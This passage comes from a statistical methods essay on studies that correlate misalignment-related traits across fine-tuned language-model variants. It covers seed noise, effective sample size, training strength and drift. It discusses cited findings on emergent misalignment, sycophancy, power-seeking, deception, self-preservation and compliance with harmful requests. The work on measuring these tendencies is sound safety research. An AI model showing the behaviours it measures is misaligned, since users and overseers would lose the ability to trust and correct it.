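| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

A study using only the first seed would have found emergent misalignment in two of the 12 models, while one using only the second would have found it in five. The seed also affected when misalignment appeared. With one seed, Qwen3-235B showed no significant misalignment up to training step 24, but with the other, this held only up to step 12.

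The two columns nevertheless correlate at 0.97, and only Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-235B swap places in the ranking. Seed noise barely changes the order because the five models differ much more than variants of a single base model usually would.

*A balloon effect* (Kim and Choi, 2026) studies how a hidden preference, such as a love of ravens, alters a model's lists of numbers or symbols. It compares each model that has a preference with a neutral one, and counts a difference only if it exceeds a threshold based on how much neutral models differ from each other. The threshold was 2 to 16 times higher when the models were fine-tuned separately than when they shared the same weights and the preference came from an instruction in the prompt. For Qwen3-4B, it rose from 0.69 to 10.76 percentage points for punctuation marks, and from 1.03 to 2.80 for hexadecimal digits.

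Kim and Choi also trained a second model for each preference with a different seed. All the main fine-tuned models chose the animal they were trained to prefer on all 40 test questions, but the incidental patterns in their output were much less repeatable. Agreement between two seeds was mostly below 20% of the agreement between two halves of the output from one seed. Although these are patterns of characters rather than traits like sycophancy, trait studies often measure side effects that the training never targeted, and those may also vary a lot between seeds.

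### Where repeated runs agree

Some fine-tuning results are much more stable. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on fictional documents about which coding style different authorities prefer, then measured which style the models used. They repeated one of these runs five times on gpt-oss-20b. Across these runs, the share of answers in one style ranged from 82% to 88% partway through training and from 82% to 86% at the end. The effects they studied were typically 30 to 60 percentage points.

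Each of these rates comes from only 200 to 245 answers, so its standard error is about 2.5 points. Five scores with that much error would typically span almost 6 points even if the five models were identical, so the experiment found no sign of training noise. It may still underestimate the noise because any two of the five runs shared 81–84% of their documents, which is why Højmark and colleagues call the spread a lower bound. They also used an earlier version of their recipe and repeated only one setting.

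The Greek models were more consistent in how they reasoned than in how often they were right, when the differences between seeds are compared with the change fine-tuning made. Models from all three seeds reasoned almost always in Greek, and fine-tuning cut the typical length of their reasoning from about 1,000 words in the base model to between 132 and 152. Relative to its average, length varied about as much as accuracy, with standard deviations of 7% and 6%.

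Every recipe in the Greek study produced models that reasoned in Greek 97% to 99% of the time. This was the study's most stable measure, but it would be one of the least useful for a correlation study, which depends on differences between variants.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) provide direct evidence on behavioural tendencies. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, with three seeds each and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than knowledge-test scores did, and some biases were close to zero with one seed but much stronger with another. Averaging over the three seeds helped, and the averages correlated with the biases of the developers' own fine-tuned versions at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

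Itzhak and colleagues also swapped the two fine-tuning datasets between the base models. The resulting models were more similar to models with the same base than to models with the same fine-tuning data. When all the variants in a study come from one base model, that large source of differences is gone, so seed noise makes up a bigger share of the remaining differences.

The effect of the random seed can vary widely even within one study. *InstructReplay* (2026) compares ways of teaching a model new facts without damaging its general behaviour, with three runs of each. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.35 to 5.29 points, depending on the method and setting. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), which concerns pretraining rather than fine-tuning, found a standard deviation of at most 0.49 points, while the gains from better data were around 5 points.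 A team therefore can't safely assume that its own runs will vary as much as those of another recipe.

### Measuring the noise

Three seeds can reveal a serious problem, but they are too few to measure its size. If scores follow a bell curve, then (k − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of seeds, s the measured standard deviation and σ the true one. With three seeds, the middle 95% of that distribution lies between 0.051 and 7.38, so the 95% interval for σ runs from s√(2/7.38) to s√(2/0.051). The Greek study's measured standard deviation was 4.4 points, which gives an interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points.

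Putting those two values into the seeds-per-recipe formula gives anywhere from 3 to about 400 seeds to confirm the 6.3-point difference, so three runs reveal little about how many are needed.

| Seeds | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the measured one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 25 | 0.78 to 1.4 |

A team can estimate the variance between seeds from several recipes instead of just one. If it trains 24 recipes twice each, half the squared difference between the two runs, averaged over the recipes, estimates this variance. The estimate is as precise as one from 25 seeds of a single recipe, provided the noise is about equally large for all recipes.

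The result still includes measurement error. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) separated this error from the differences caused by training in image generators. They trained 25 models from the same recipe, had each one generate ten sets of images, and scored every set on how closely it resembled real photographs. The standard deviation between sets from the same model was 0.137 on average, and the standard deviation between the 25 models' average scores was 0.438. The variance of those averages includes a tenth of the sampling variance, and subtracting it leaves a standard deviation of 0.436 from training. Generating more images would shrink only the sampling part. A team studying traits can separate the two by evaluating each trained model more than once, or by subtracting the squared standard error of a model's score from the variance between models.

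### Error or real variation

A variant's trait score has three parts:

trait score = recipe effect + seed effect + measurement error

The recipe effect is the average score over all possible seeds. A developer who wants to know whether data that increases sycophancy also tends to increase power-seeking is asking about recipe effects, so the seed effect is error. A tester who wants to predict one finished model's power-seeking from its sycophancy score wants to measure the seed effect too, because it is part of that model's tendencies.

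Suppose that, for both traits, recipes account for 50 units of variance, seeds for 30 and measurement for 20. The reliability of a score is then 0.5 for the developer's question and 0.8 for the tester's. The attenuation formula needs the reliability that matches the question, and splitting a test into halves gives only the tester's.

The team in the invented study trained each recipe only once, so the reliabilities of 0.71 and 0.44 count differences caused by seeds as real differences between variants. If seeds caused three eighths of the real differences, as in this example, the reliabilities for a question about recipes would be 0.44 and 0.27. Detecting a true correlation of 0.3 between recipe effects would then take about 720 variants instead of 280.

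That calculation assumes that a seed moves the two traits independently, but one run can shift several measures together. In the Greek study, seed 43 lowered accuracy and made the model leave out the requested final line. These effects may be partly linked because the scoring program looks for the answer in that line first. Similarly, a run that happened to weaken the base model's safety training more than usual could raise both sycophancy and power-seeking. Seeds don't always shift measures together, though. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both seeds but significantly less truthful with only one.

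In a study of recipes, seed effects that both traits share can create a correlation between them, as any other shared error can. The table uses the variances above, with one run per recipe.

| Correlation between recipe effects | Correlation between seed effects | True correlation across individual models | Expected observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
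| 0 | 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

In the last row, the choice of recipe has no common effect on the two traits, so a developer would be wrong to take the observed correlation of 0.18 as evidence of a side effect. A tester could still use the correlation, because the more sycophantic models are more power-seeking on average.

### A second seed or a new recipe

For a question about recipes, a team that can afford a fixed number of training runs has to choose between many recipes with one seed each and fewer recipes with several. Averaging over k seeds raises the reliability R by as much as making a test k times longer does in the Spearman–Brown formula, if each new run has its own seed and measurement errors. The total number of runs, which is k times the number of recipes needed, is then roughly proportional to

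[1 + (k − 1)R]² / (kR²)

Going from one seed to two reduces this total only if (1 + R)² is less than 2, that is, if R is below about 0.41. The best number of seeds is about (1 − R)/R, the ratio of error variance to recipe variance. This is one seed when R is 0.5, two when R is 0.33 and four when R is 0.2.

The next table gives the number of runs needed to detect a true correlation of 0.3 between recipe effects with 80% power, assuming that both traits have the same reliability and that the seed affects each trait independently.

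| Reliability with one run per recipe | Runs with one seed per recipe | Runs with two seeds per recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 176 | 254 (127 recipes) |
| 0.5 | 347 | 388 (194 recipes) |
| 0.3 | 967 | 816 (408 recipes) |

Training new recipes is therefore a better use of runs than repeating recipes with a second seed, unless most of the variance is noise. Even at a reliability of 0.3, training two seeds per recipe reduces the total number of runs needed by only 16%. This comparison leaves out the work of making a new dataset, which a second seed doesn't require.

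More seeds won't fix a study whose recipes hardly differ. In Hoque and Hossain's experiment, the average error rates at the four training sizes differed by less than seed noise alone would normally produce. Recipes this similar add little but noise to a correlation, so replacing them with more varied ones would help more than running them with more seeds.

The best reason to train a second seed of each recipe is to expose seed effects shared by both traits, which adding recipes can't do. Correlating sycophancy in one training run with power-seeking in another run of the same recipe removes these shared effects, just as using separate evaluation runs removes shared measurement errors. In the example above, if the recipe effects correlate at 0.3, this correlation would average 0.15 whether or not the seed effects are shared. If the recipe effects are uncorrelated, it would average zero. Correlating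 each trait with itself across the two runs gives the reliability for recipes, here 0.5, and dividing 0.15 by 0.5 recovers the true 0.3.

The team could do this check with fewer training runs by repeating only some of the recipes. The recipe effect cancels in the difference between two runs of one recipe, so if the sycophancy differences correlate with the power-seeking differences, the seed probably affects both traits (or the measurements share errors). If the seed effects on the two traits correlate at 0.6, measurement error would reduce the correlation between the differences to 0.36, and the team would need to repeat 59 recipes to detect it with 80% power. Repeating 24 would give a good estimate of the size of the seed noise but would often miss the correlation.

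The team should also avoid giving one group of recipes the first seed and another group the second. All five models in the emergent misalignment table have a larger effect with the second seed. This could be a coincidence, but the same seed may put the training data in the same order for every model and shift all their scores in the same direction. Using a different seed for every run avoids the problem. If a study has already reused a few seeds, subtracting each seed's average score from the scores of its runs before computing the correlation removes the common shift.

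For the tester's question about individual models, a second run of a recipe counts as a new observation because it produces a new model. But it shares its recipe effect with the first run, so it adds less information than a variant from a new recipe. A study of individual models should therefore use as many different recipes as it can, with one seed each.

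## What counts as one observation when variants are related

Variants from different recipes can be related, just as two runs of one recipe are, if they share a base model, a dataset or a training method. The sample-size formulas count every variant as independent, so they overstate what a study of related variants can detect.

### Effective sample size

When a team pools variants of several base models, variants that share a base model partly repeat the same observation. If one of them is unusually sycophantic, the others probably are too. In the invented study, all ten variants come from one base model. Whatever that model contributes is the same for each variant, so it disappears when the formula for r subtracts the averages. The result then holds only for variants of that base model.

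The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this resemblance as the correlation between the scores of two variants from the same group. It equals the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between groups. At an ICC of 0, variants in the same group are no more alike than any others, and at an ICC of 1, their scores are identical.

To see how this affects r, suppose that sycophancy and power-seeking are unrelated, and that both scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The observed correlation is then roughly the average of the products xy over the n variants. With independent variants, this average has a variance of 1/n. If the variants come in groups of m, the products of two variants in the same group have a covariance of ICCₓ × ICCᵧ, and every variant has m − 1 such partners. The variance of r therefore grows to [1 + (m − 1) × ICCₓ × ICCᵧ]/n. Independent variants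 would give the same variance if there were only

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ICCₓ × ICCᵧ]

Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark with 8 base models and 13 variants of each, 104 in total. If both ICCs were 0.5, the denominator would be 1 + 12 × 0.25 = 4, so the 104 variants would count as about 26 independent observations.

| ICC of both traits | Effective sample size of 104 variants | Minimum detectable correlation |
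|---|---|---|
| 0 | 104 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 70 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 26 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.85 |

Ignoring the groups also produces more false positives. If both ICCs are 0.5, a team that used the significance threshold for 104 independent variants would find a significant correlation between unrelated traits about a third of the time, instead of 5%.

The loss is large only if both traits cluster. With ICCs of 0.9 and 0.1, the 104 variants still count as 50 independent observations. When both traits cluster, training more variants of the same base models soon adds little. With 8 base models and ICCs of 0.5, the effective sample size cannot exceed 8/0.25, or 32, however many variants the team trains. Doubling the number of base models to 16, with 13 variants each, raises the effective sample size from 26 to 52.

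Variants can belong to more than one kind of group. In this benchmark, each dataset also appears eight times, once per base model, so the denominator gains a second term, 7 times the product of the two traits' ICCs for datasets. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide rough values for both kinds of ICC in *Alignment Forecasting*, which tests whether AI can predict, before a model is fine-tuned on a dataset, which of 16 failure modes will become more common. Among their training cases, differences between failure modes explained 8% of the variance in the yes-or-no outcome, datasets explained 33% and models 19%. The other 40% came from noise and from datasets affecting some models more than others.

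For a single failure mode, those shares correspond to an ICC of about 0.36 for datasets and 0.21 for models. With 8 base models and 13 datasets, the effective sample size is about 43. This estimate is only illustrative, because Chen and colleagues describe their shares as upper limits, and scores on a continuous scale may cluster differently. Base models may also matter more in the benchmark. When Domingues and colleagues ranked the eight base models separately for each dataset, the rankings correlated at 0.80 on average, so a base model that became badly misaligned on one dataset usually did so on others.

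Variants that share a training method can be more alike than variants that share a base model. Hunter and colleagues trained models towards 24 traits, one at a time, and recorded how this changed the other traits. These spillover effects correlated at 0.71 between different models fine-tuned on example answers, but at only 0.42 between that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same model.

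Variants can also be related because the same model wrote their training text. In an earlier version of the experiment, the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary answers written by other models. Llama's traits tended to move towards those of the model that wrote the answers, with a correlation of 0.90 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for GPT-4.1 mini. For a third model, the correlation was 0.38, no better than chance. Ten datasets written by one model may therefore push ten variants in a similar direction.

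### Variants, answers and pairs of traits

Some studies report far more observations than they have variants because they count something other than variants. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) made 13 variants of gpt-oss-20b by fine-tuning it on different tasks that involved predicting its own behaviour. An AI auditor tried to get each variant to misbehave in 100 scenarios, and a judge scored the conversations. On average, the variants scored worse than the base model. To find out which behaviours were associated with the worse scores, the researchers subtracted the base model's scores from each variant's scores in the same scenario, which gave 13 × 100 = 1,300 rows.

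They used these rows to predict changes in how concerning a conversation was from changes in 29 specific behaviours. Cooperation with human misuse was the strongest predictor. If it rose by one standard deviation, concern rose by 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 0.73.

The large number of rows helps show whether the judge finds a conversation more concerning when a variant cooperates with misuse more than the base model did in the same scenario. The rows show less precisely whether variants that cooperate more on average are also more concerning on average. That question has 13 observations, enough to detect a correlation of 0.71 or more.

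Even for the question about conversations, 1,300 overstates the number of independent observations. All 13 rows for a scenario are differences from the same base-model conversation, so an unusual base-model answer shifts all of them. If the base model's scores vary as much as a variant's, and nothing else links the rows, two rows from one scenario correlate at 0.5 on each score. By the formula above, the 1,300 rows are then equivalent to about 325 independent rows when testing a correlation between two scores. Zeng and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling individual rows, which ignores this link. Resampling whole scenarios would account for it, and resampling variants as well would show how much the result depends on these 13 variants.

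Other studies count pairs of traits. Hunter and colleagues tested whether correlations between human personality traits predict spillover in language models, and found a rank correlation of 0.32 over 1,909 observations. Each observation is the change in one trait after fine-tuning a model towards another, and the total comes from scoring 83 variants on the 23 traits each was not trained towards. Human psychology therefore gives some guidance about which traits are linked, but the 0.32 does not measure how strongly any two traits correlate across variants.

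These observations also cluster by trait, because each trait appears in many of them. The human correlations predicted spillover onto narcissism, power-seeking and two other traits fairly well (rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.71), but not onto self-preservation (−0.14). A different list of 24 traits could therefore give a noticeably different overall result, even with 1,909 observations.

Accounting for related observations can change a conclusion. Chen and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 2,336 combinations of base model, dataset and failure mode, which came from 154 variants and 20 datasets. One predictor was how often the base model showed the failure mode before fine-tuning. Its p-value was 0.003 when the combinations were treated as independent, but 0.09 when standard errors were clustered by dataset. The predictor has the same value for every dataset used with a given base model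 and failure mode, so clustering by base model might weaken the evidence further.

### Correlations within and between groups

Suppose the team adds ten variants of a second base model to the invented study. Their scores follow the same pattern as those of the first ten, but are all 15 points higher on both traits. The correlation is still 0.02 within each base model, but it is 0.73 across all 20 variants. If the second set were instead 15 points higher on sycophancy and 15 points lower on power-seeking, the pooled correlation would be about −0.73. The size and sign of the pooled correlation therefore come almost entirely from comparing two base models.

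In general, the pooled correlation is a weighted sum:

pooled r = √(BₓBᵧ) × r between groups + √[(1 − Bₓ)(1 − Bᵧ)] × r within groups

Here B is the share of a trait's variance that lies between groups, and r between groups is the correlation between group averages, weighted by group size. In the first example, B is 0.67 for sycophancy and 0.80 for power-seeking. With two groups, the correlation between averages is always 1 or −1. Here it is 1, so the first term is 0.73. The second term is close to zero.

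Chen and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in real data. Failure modes that were more common before fine-tuning were also more likely to increase, but within a single failure mode, the models that got worse tended to have started slightly lower. The researchers attribute the second pattern largely to scoring the outcome as a gain over the starting rate, since a model that starts higher has a smaller measured gain.

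The correlation a tester needs depends on the variants being tested. For new variants of a familiar base model, the tester needs the correlation within base models. To compare products built on different base models, the tester can also use differences between base models, but the sample size for those differences is the number of base models.

#### Centring and mixed models

Centring subtracts each group's average from its members' scores, which removes the differences between groups and loses little information. Centring 104 variants on their 8 base models leaves as much information as 97 independent variants. Centring on both the base models and the 13 datasets leaves as much as 85, which is just enough to detect a correlation of 0.3. However, centring also removes real differences between variants while leaving the measurement error, so the centred scores are less reliable and the study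 may need more variants.

Domingues and colleagues centred only on datasets, so differences between base models remained. Ministral 3 14B had the largest average increase in all eight behaviours, while Qwen3.8-27B barely changed in any of them. After centring on datasets, Ministral's variants still tend to lie above average in all eight behaviours and Qwen's below, which raises the correlation between every pair of behaviours.

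A mixed model is a statistical model that treats each trait score as the sum of an overall average, a contribution from the base model, a contribution from the dataset and a remainder specific to the variant. It estimates the correlations between the two traits' contributions at all levels together, and its variance estimates give the ICCs needed to calculate the effective sample size. With few groups, however, it can reliably detect only strong correlations. With 8 base models, the correlation between their contributions would have to be about 0.85 or more.

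### Training strength

Some variants move further from the base model than others because they trained for longer, at a higher learning rate or on more forceful data. If training raises both sycophancy and power-seeking, the variants with stronger training will score higher on both, even if nothing links these two traits in particular.

In the invented study, fine-tuning raised sycophancy by 20 points on average and power-seeking by 15. Suppose the team trains a new set of variants whose training strength has a standard deviation of 30% of its average, and both effects grow in proportion to strength. This adds a standard deviation of 6 points to sycophancy and 4.5 points to power-seeking, and the two additions are perfectly correlated. If all other variation is unrelated and has the variances from the original table, the correlation is

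6 × 4.5 / √[(36 + 30.7) × (20.25 + 16)] = 0.55

Nearly any other trait that fine-tuning changes would correlate with both in the same way.

Hunter and colleagues found this tendency in 237 successful attempts to increase or decrease a trait by training or prompting. The average change in the other traits, ignoring direction, was typically about a quarter of the change in the target trait. It was larger when the target trait changed more (rank correlation 0.45), and this held for every method they used (0.33 to 0.54).

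The same fine-tuning settings can affect some models more than others. Domingues and colleagues used one configuration for all eight base models, and suggest that Qwen3.8-27B may have been less affected because the LoRA adapter changed the attention part of only 16 of its 64 layers. Datasets also differ in strength. Chen and colleagues had an AI rate how coherently each dataset pushed a model towards each failure mode. A dataset's highest rating correlated at 0.79 with the number of failure modes that increased, so a dataset that strongly teaches one kind of misbehaviour usually increases several others.

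A general loss of capability is another possible common cause, since a less capable model may give worse answers on every test. Domingues and colleagues correlated the change in capability with four of their behaviours. The correlations ranged from −0.04 for discrimination to −0.27 for hallucination, so loss of capability explained little of the misbehaviour.

A team can check whether training strength explains the correlation by recording each variant's number of training steps and the change in the trait its recipe targets. If the correlation disappears among variants of similar strength, it gives a developer little reason to expect a specific side effect. A tester could still use the correlation as a warning sign if the variants to be tested also differ in training strength.

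### Drift and the neutral-data experiments

Fine-tuning can change traits even if the data has nothing to do with them. Hunter and colleagues use "drift" to mean changes that don't depend on the target trait, and they measured it in two ways. For each trait, they averaged the spillover from fine-tuning towards all the others. They also fine-tuned three copies of each of three models on neutral datasets, which had the same format as the trait datasets but targeted no trait.

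The table gives some of the results for Qwen3.5-9B. The unit is one standard deviation of the scores of individual answers, after a logit transformation.

| Trait | Average spillover from other traits | Change after neutral data |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Caring about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

The two measures correlated at 0.46 over 24 traits and three models. This moderately supports the idea that each model drifts in its own direction, although three neutral runs per model give only a rough estimate. For most traits of Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning on neutral data had a much smaller effect than fine-tuning on the trait itself.

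Drift may be partly a loss of assistant training. Qwen's developers also released a version of Qwen3.5-9B without that training. Across traits, the difference between the two versions correlated at 0.88 with the average spillover and at 0.43 with the changes after neutral data. If almost any fine-tuning partly undoes assistant training, several unwanted traits will rise together.

The researchers also looked for drift in an earlier set of 24 variants of Qwen3-8B-Base by measuring how each variant's internal activity differed from the base model's on 50 neutral prompts. In all 276 pairs of variants, the two changes pointed in broadly similar directions, even for traits that had behaved as opposites. One shared direction made up about half the length of each change. Once the researchers removed it, the supposedly opposite traits were no more opposed than random pairs.

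If every variant drifts by the same amount, the averages change but the correlation r does not. Drift produces a correlation across variants only if some drift further than others, as they would with different amounts of training. In an analysis of pairs of traits, even constant drift matters, because the same change recurs every time a trait appears. Drift alone predicted the spillover from fine-tuning with a rank correlation of 0.58. The best predictor, results from other models, reached 0.71, so much of the agreement between models could be drift. Subtracting each trait's average spillover before comparing models would separate drift from the rest of that agreement.

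Other studies have used harmless data as a baseline. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned each model on six sets of factual questions and answers, and counted a failure mode as increased only if it rose clearly more than it had in those runs. Domingues and colleagues trained control variants mostly on the same prompts as the harmful datasets, but with good answers. The controls' overall misalignment score barely changed (−0.023 on average, against 0.233 for the harmful data), but deception fell by 0.114, so controls can change on individual traits.

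A correlation study would benefit from training some neutral variants for different lengths of time. If sycophancy and power-seeking rise together in these variants, drift could explain at least part of the correlation in the main sample.

### The choice of recipes defines the population

A correlation describes the kind of variants that the team trained. Roberts, Moore and colleagues (*Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, 2023) made populations without any fine-tuning, by switching off a different random 10% of one model's neurons for each member. They rejected mixtures of different models because a behaviour may exist in only some of them. They chose 50 members as a compromise between population size and the computation required, and gave statistical power little weight because they thought a false negative was unlikely to do harm. That reasoning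 is less convincing for a study of whether sycophancy is a sign of power-seeking. Randomly weakened copies of a model are also a different population from the variants that companies make by fine-tuning on their own data.

Fine-tuned variants can differ widely even if they share a base model. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 121 variants of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma3-12B-it with their base models. Misalignment rose on average in many categories, but the standard deviation between variants was often larger than the average rise. If the changes follow a bell curve, at least about one variant in six became less misaligned in each of those categories.

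#### Extreme variants

A wider range of recipes usually gives a stronger correlation. If the relationship is a straight line with constant scatter, multiplying the standard deviation of sycophancy by u changes a correlation r to

ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Doubling the spread of sycophancy among the variants raises a correlation of 0.3 to 0.53, which a study can detect with 26 variants instead of 85. Halving the spread lowers the correlation to 0.16, which takes more than 300 variants to detect. A team can therefore use far fewer variants by including recipes designed to produce extreme sycophancy, but the resulting 0.53 would overstate how well sycophancy predicts power-seeking among ordinary customer-service models. The slope, the number of extra points of power-seeking per extra point of sycophancy, stays the same when the spread changes, so it is safer to compare between studies.

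The relationship may not stay linear at the extremes, however. Domingues and colleagues found that variants with equal overall misalignment often differed in which behaviours had changed, but the most misaligned variants had changed in similar ways. They suggest a ceiling effect, since badly misaligned variants have less room to differ. A study of only these variants could miss distinctions that are clear among milder ones.

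#### Excluded failures

Dropping variants after seeing their scores also changes the population. Hunter and colleagues excluded 24 of 240 attempts because they failed to move their target trait by at least 0.2 units. This makes sense for studying what happens when training towards a trait succeeds. But nine of the ten failed fine-tuning runs targeted agreeableness, care for animals, care for the user or neuroticism, so the remaining variants under-represent training towards those traits.

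Selecting variants by the traits under study is riskier. Suppose sycophancy and power-seeking are unrelated and equally variable, and a team keeps only the half of its variants with the highest combined score because the rest seem uninteresting. The two traits will correlate at about −0.47 in the remaining variants, since a variant with low sycophancy is kept only if it scores high on power-seeking. Discarding the highest-scoring half as broken would produce the same false correlation. A team can avoid this by setting exclusion rules before scoring the traits and basing them on something other than the traits, such as whether training finished. It can also report the correlation with and without the excluded variants.

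## What studies with 24 to 104 models could detect

Three studies from 2026 scored dozens of models on many traits and looked for traits that rise and fall together. Hunter and colleagues pushed three base models towards 24 traits, one at a time. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight base models on 13 harmful datasets, and Petrova and Burden tested 24 released models. All three studies found strong shared patterns. But many of the models in each study are related, and once this is accounted for, none of the studies could reliably detect a medium correlation between a given pair of traits.

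| Study | Models | Minimum detectable correlation | Effective sample size | Minimum detectable correlation at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter and colleagues, all models made from one base model | 73 to 89 | 0.29 to 0.32 | about 50 | 0.39 |
| Hunter and colleagues, only models fine-tuned on example answers | 14 to 18 | 0.62 to 0.69 | 14 to 18 | 0.62 to 0.69 |
| Domingues and colleagues, all variants | 104 | 0.27 | 12 | 0.73 |
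| Domingues and colleagues, variants from one dataset | 8 | 0.85 | 8 | 0.85 |
| Petrova and Burden | 24 | 0.55 | 10 | 0.79 |

The effective sample sizes are rough. The 12 and the 10 are correct if each trait clusters as strongly as the models' overall scores do, and the 50 is correct if models pushed towards the same trait have an intraclass correlation of 0.5. Traits that cluster less would have larger effective sample sizes. All the figures are also calculated as if scores were perfectly reliable, so the smallest correlations the studies could really detect are somewhat larger.

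### Models pushed towards one trait at a time

Hunter and colleagues used four methods to push a model towards a trait: describing the trait in the system prompt, putting eight example answers in the prompt, fine-tuning the model on 50 example answers, and reinforcement learning with a judge's score for the trait as the reward. They ran each combination of trait, method and base model once, then scored the result on all 24 traits with at least 100 questions per trait.

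The researchers used factor analysis to look for groups of traits. This method looks for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that would explain the correlations among many measured traits. A trait's loading is its correlation with a factor. The analysis covered the 19 traits that most resemble human personality traits. It included the models from every successful attempt and some models fine-tuned away from a trait, for a total of 89 models for Qwen3.5-9B, 75 for Qwen3.5-9B-Base and 73 for Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

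Only 48, 53 and 50 of the models in the three groups are fine-tuned variants. The others have the base model's weights and differ only in their prompts. A study of the fine-tuned variants alone could detect a correlation of 0.38 or 0.39.

Three factors explained about half of the variance.

| Factor | Traits with the strongest loadings |
|---|---|
| Grandiosity | Narcissism 0.86, claiming superintelligence 0.85, risk affinity 0.83, power-seeking 0.81, sycophancy 0.73 |
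| Warmth | Agreeableness 0.88, caring about the user 0.83, punitiveness −0.68 |
| Principle | Honesty-humility 0.92, cooperation 0.78, rule-based ethics 0.75 |

(The factor names are informal labels for these loadings.)

Sycophancy and power-seeking load on the same factor. If the other two factors add little, their correlation is roughly the product of their loadings on that factor, 0.73 × 0.81 = 0.59. With 50 independent models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.59 would run from 0.37 to 0.75, clearly above zero.

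However, a few models strongly influence that estimate. Each base model has at most four variants pushed towards sycophancy, one per method. A push typically moves the target trait about four times as far as other traits, and r depends on squared distances from the average, so four of the 89 Qwen3.5-9B models could account for around a third of the variance in sycophancy. The correlation might be quite different among models not pushed towards either trait.

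#### How independent the three base models are

Hunter and colleagues repeated the factor analysis for each base model and compared the loadings using Tucker's congruence coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of loadings are proportional. By convention, 0.85 or more indicates the same factor. All three factors reached at least 0.92, while 95% of comparisons with randomly shuffled scores stayed below 0.58, so chance is a poor explanation for them.

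But the three base models are not independent tests. Two are versions of the same model, and all three received the same example answers and questions. The researchers acknowledge that their training text never expresses just one trait. If the example answers for sycophancy also sounded grandiose, every base model could learn the same link from them. To limit this, the researchers scored each reference answer on all the other traits and replaced questions whose answers differed too much on several of them. This removes the most obvious overlaps but not subtle ones.

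One judge graded every trait. When a second judge regraded 1,200 answers, the two sets of grades had a rank correlation of 0.92 overall and between 0.69 and 0.95 for individual traits. That is good agreement, although two judges can share a bias.

The result also depends on combining the four methods. The models fine-tuned on example answers support only one or two factors. This could be because fine-tuning produces a simpler pattern, or because 14 to 18 models are too few to show the other factors across 19 traits.

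#### Correlations have no direction

Finding a factor that links two traits doesn't establish how training one will change the other. Training towards honesty-humility lowered narcissism by 0.59 standard deviations, but training towards narcissism lowered honesty-humility by only 0.08. With fine-tuning on example answers, the effect of training trait A on trait B was only weakly correlated with the effect of training B on A (rank correlation 0.18). The correlation was stronger with reinforcement learning (0.56).

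### Eight base models and 13 harmful datasets

Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in 104 variants, one for each combination of base model and dataset. Because some base models already misbehaved often, they expressed each change as a share of the room left for it to grow:

change = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 60% to 80% therefore counts as 0.5. Using raw differences instead gave nearly the same correlation structure.

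Not every variant has all eight scores. The researchers left out questions on the subject of a variant's training data, and dropped a behaviour if fewer than 100 questions remained or if the dataset trained it directly. Sycophancy and hallucination therefore have scores for 80 variants, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks for 72. Even if all the variants were independent, the smallest detectable correlation involving sycophancy would be 0.31 instead of 0.27.

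The researchers subtracted each dataset's average, then used principal component analysis, which is related to factor analysis. It finds the weighted sum of the scores with the most variance, then the one with the most variance that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component explained 77.5% of the variance, and all eight behaviours contributed to it in the same direction. The second explained 9.8% and consisted mostly of deception. The third explained 4.1% and consisted mostly of chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

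They summarised this as an effective number of dimensions, which would be 8 for eight unrelated behaviours and 1 for eight perfectly correlated ones. The result was 1.63, compared with 7.38 for shuffled scores. For eight behaviours, this number equals 8/(1 + 7q), where q is the average squared correlation. Solving for q gives 0.56, so a typical correlation between two behaviours is √0.56, or 0.75.

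#### Susceptible base models

The researchers centred the scores only by dataset, so the first component could mostly reflect the difference between base models that are susceptible to everything, such as Ministral 3 14B, and those that barely change, such as Qwen3.8-27B.

The published results allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. The datasets' rankings of the base models have an average correlation of 0.80. If that average approximates the intraclass correlation, base models account for about 80% of the variance that remains after centring on datasets. The 104 variants then carry about as much information as 12 independent ones, enough to detect a correlation of 0.73 or higher, which is just below the typical correlation of 0.75.

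The correlations between the eight base models' average scores are even higher, typically 0.86. If 80% of the variance lies between base models, the correlation within a base model has to satisfy

0.75 = 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × (correlation within a base model)

which gives about 0.3. If the share is only 60%, the answer is about 0.6. Both values are compatible with the published figures, so the 77.5% doesn't show how closely behaviours move together in variants of one base model. Domingues and colleagues could find out from their existing scores by subtracting the base-model averages as well.

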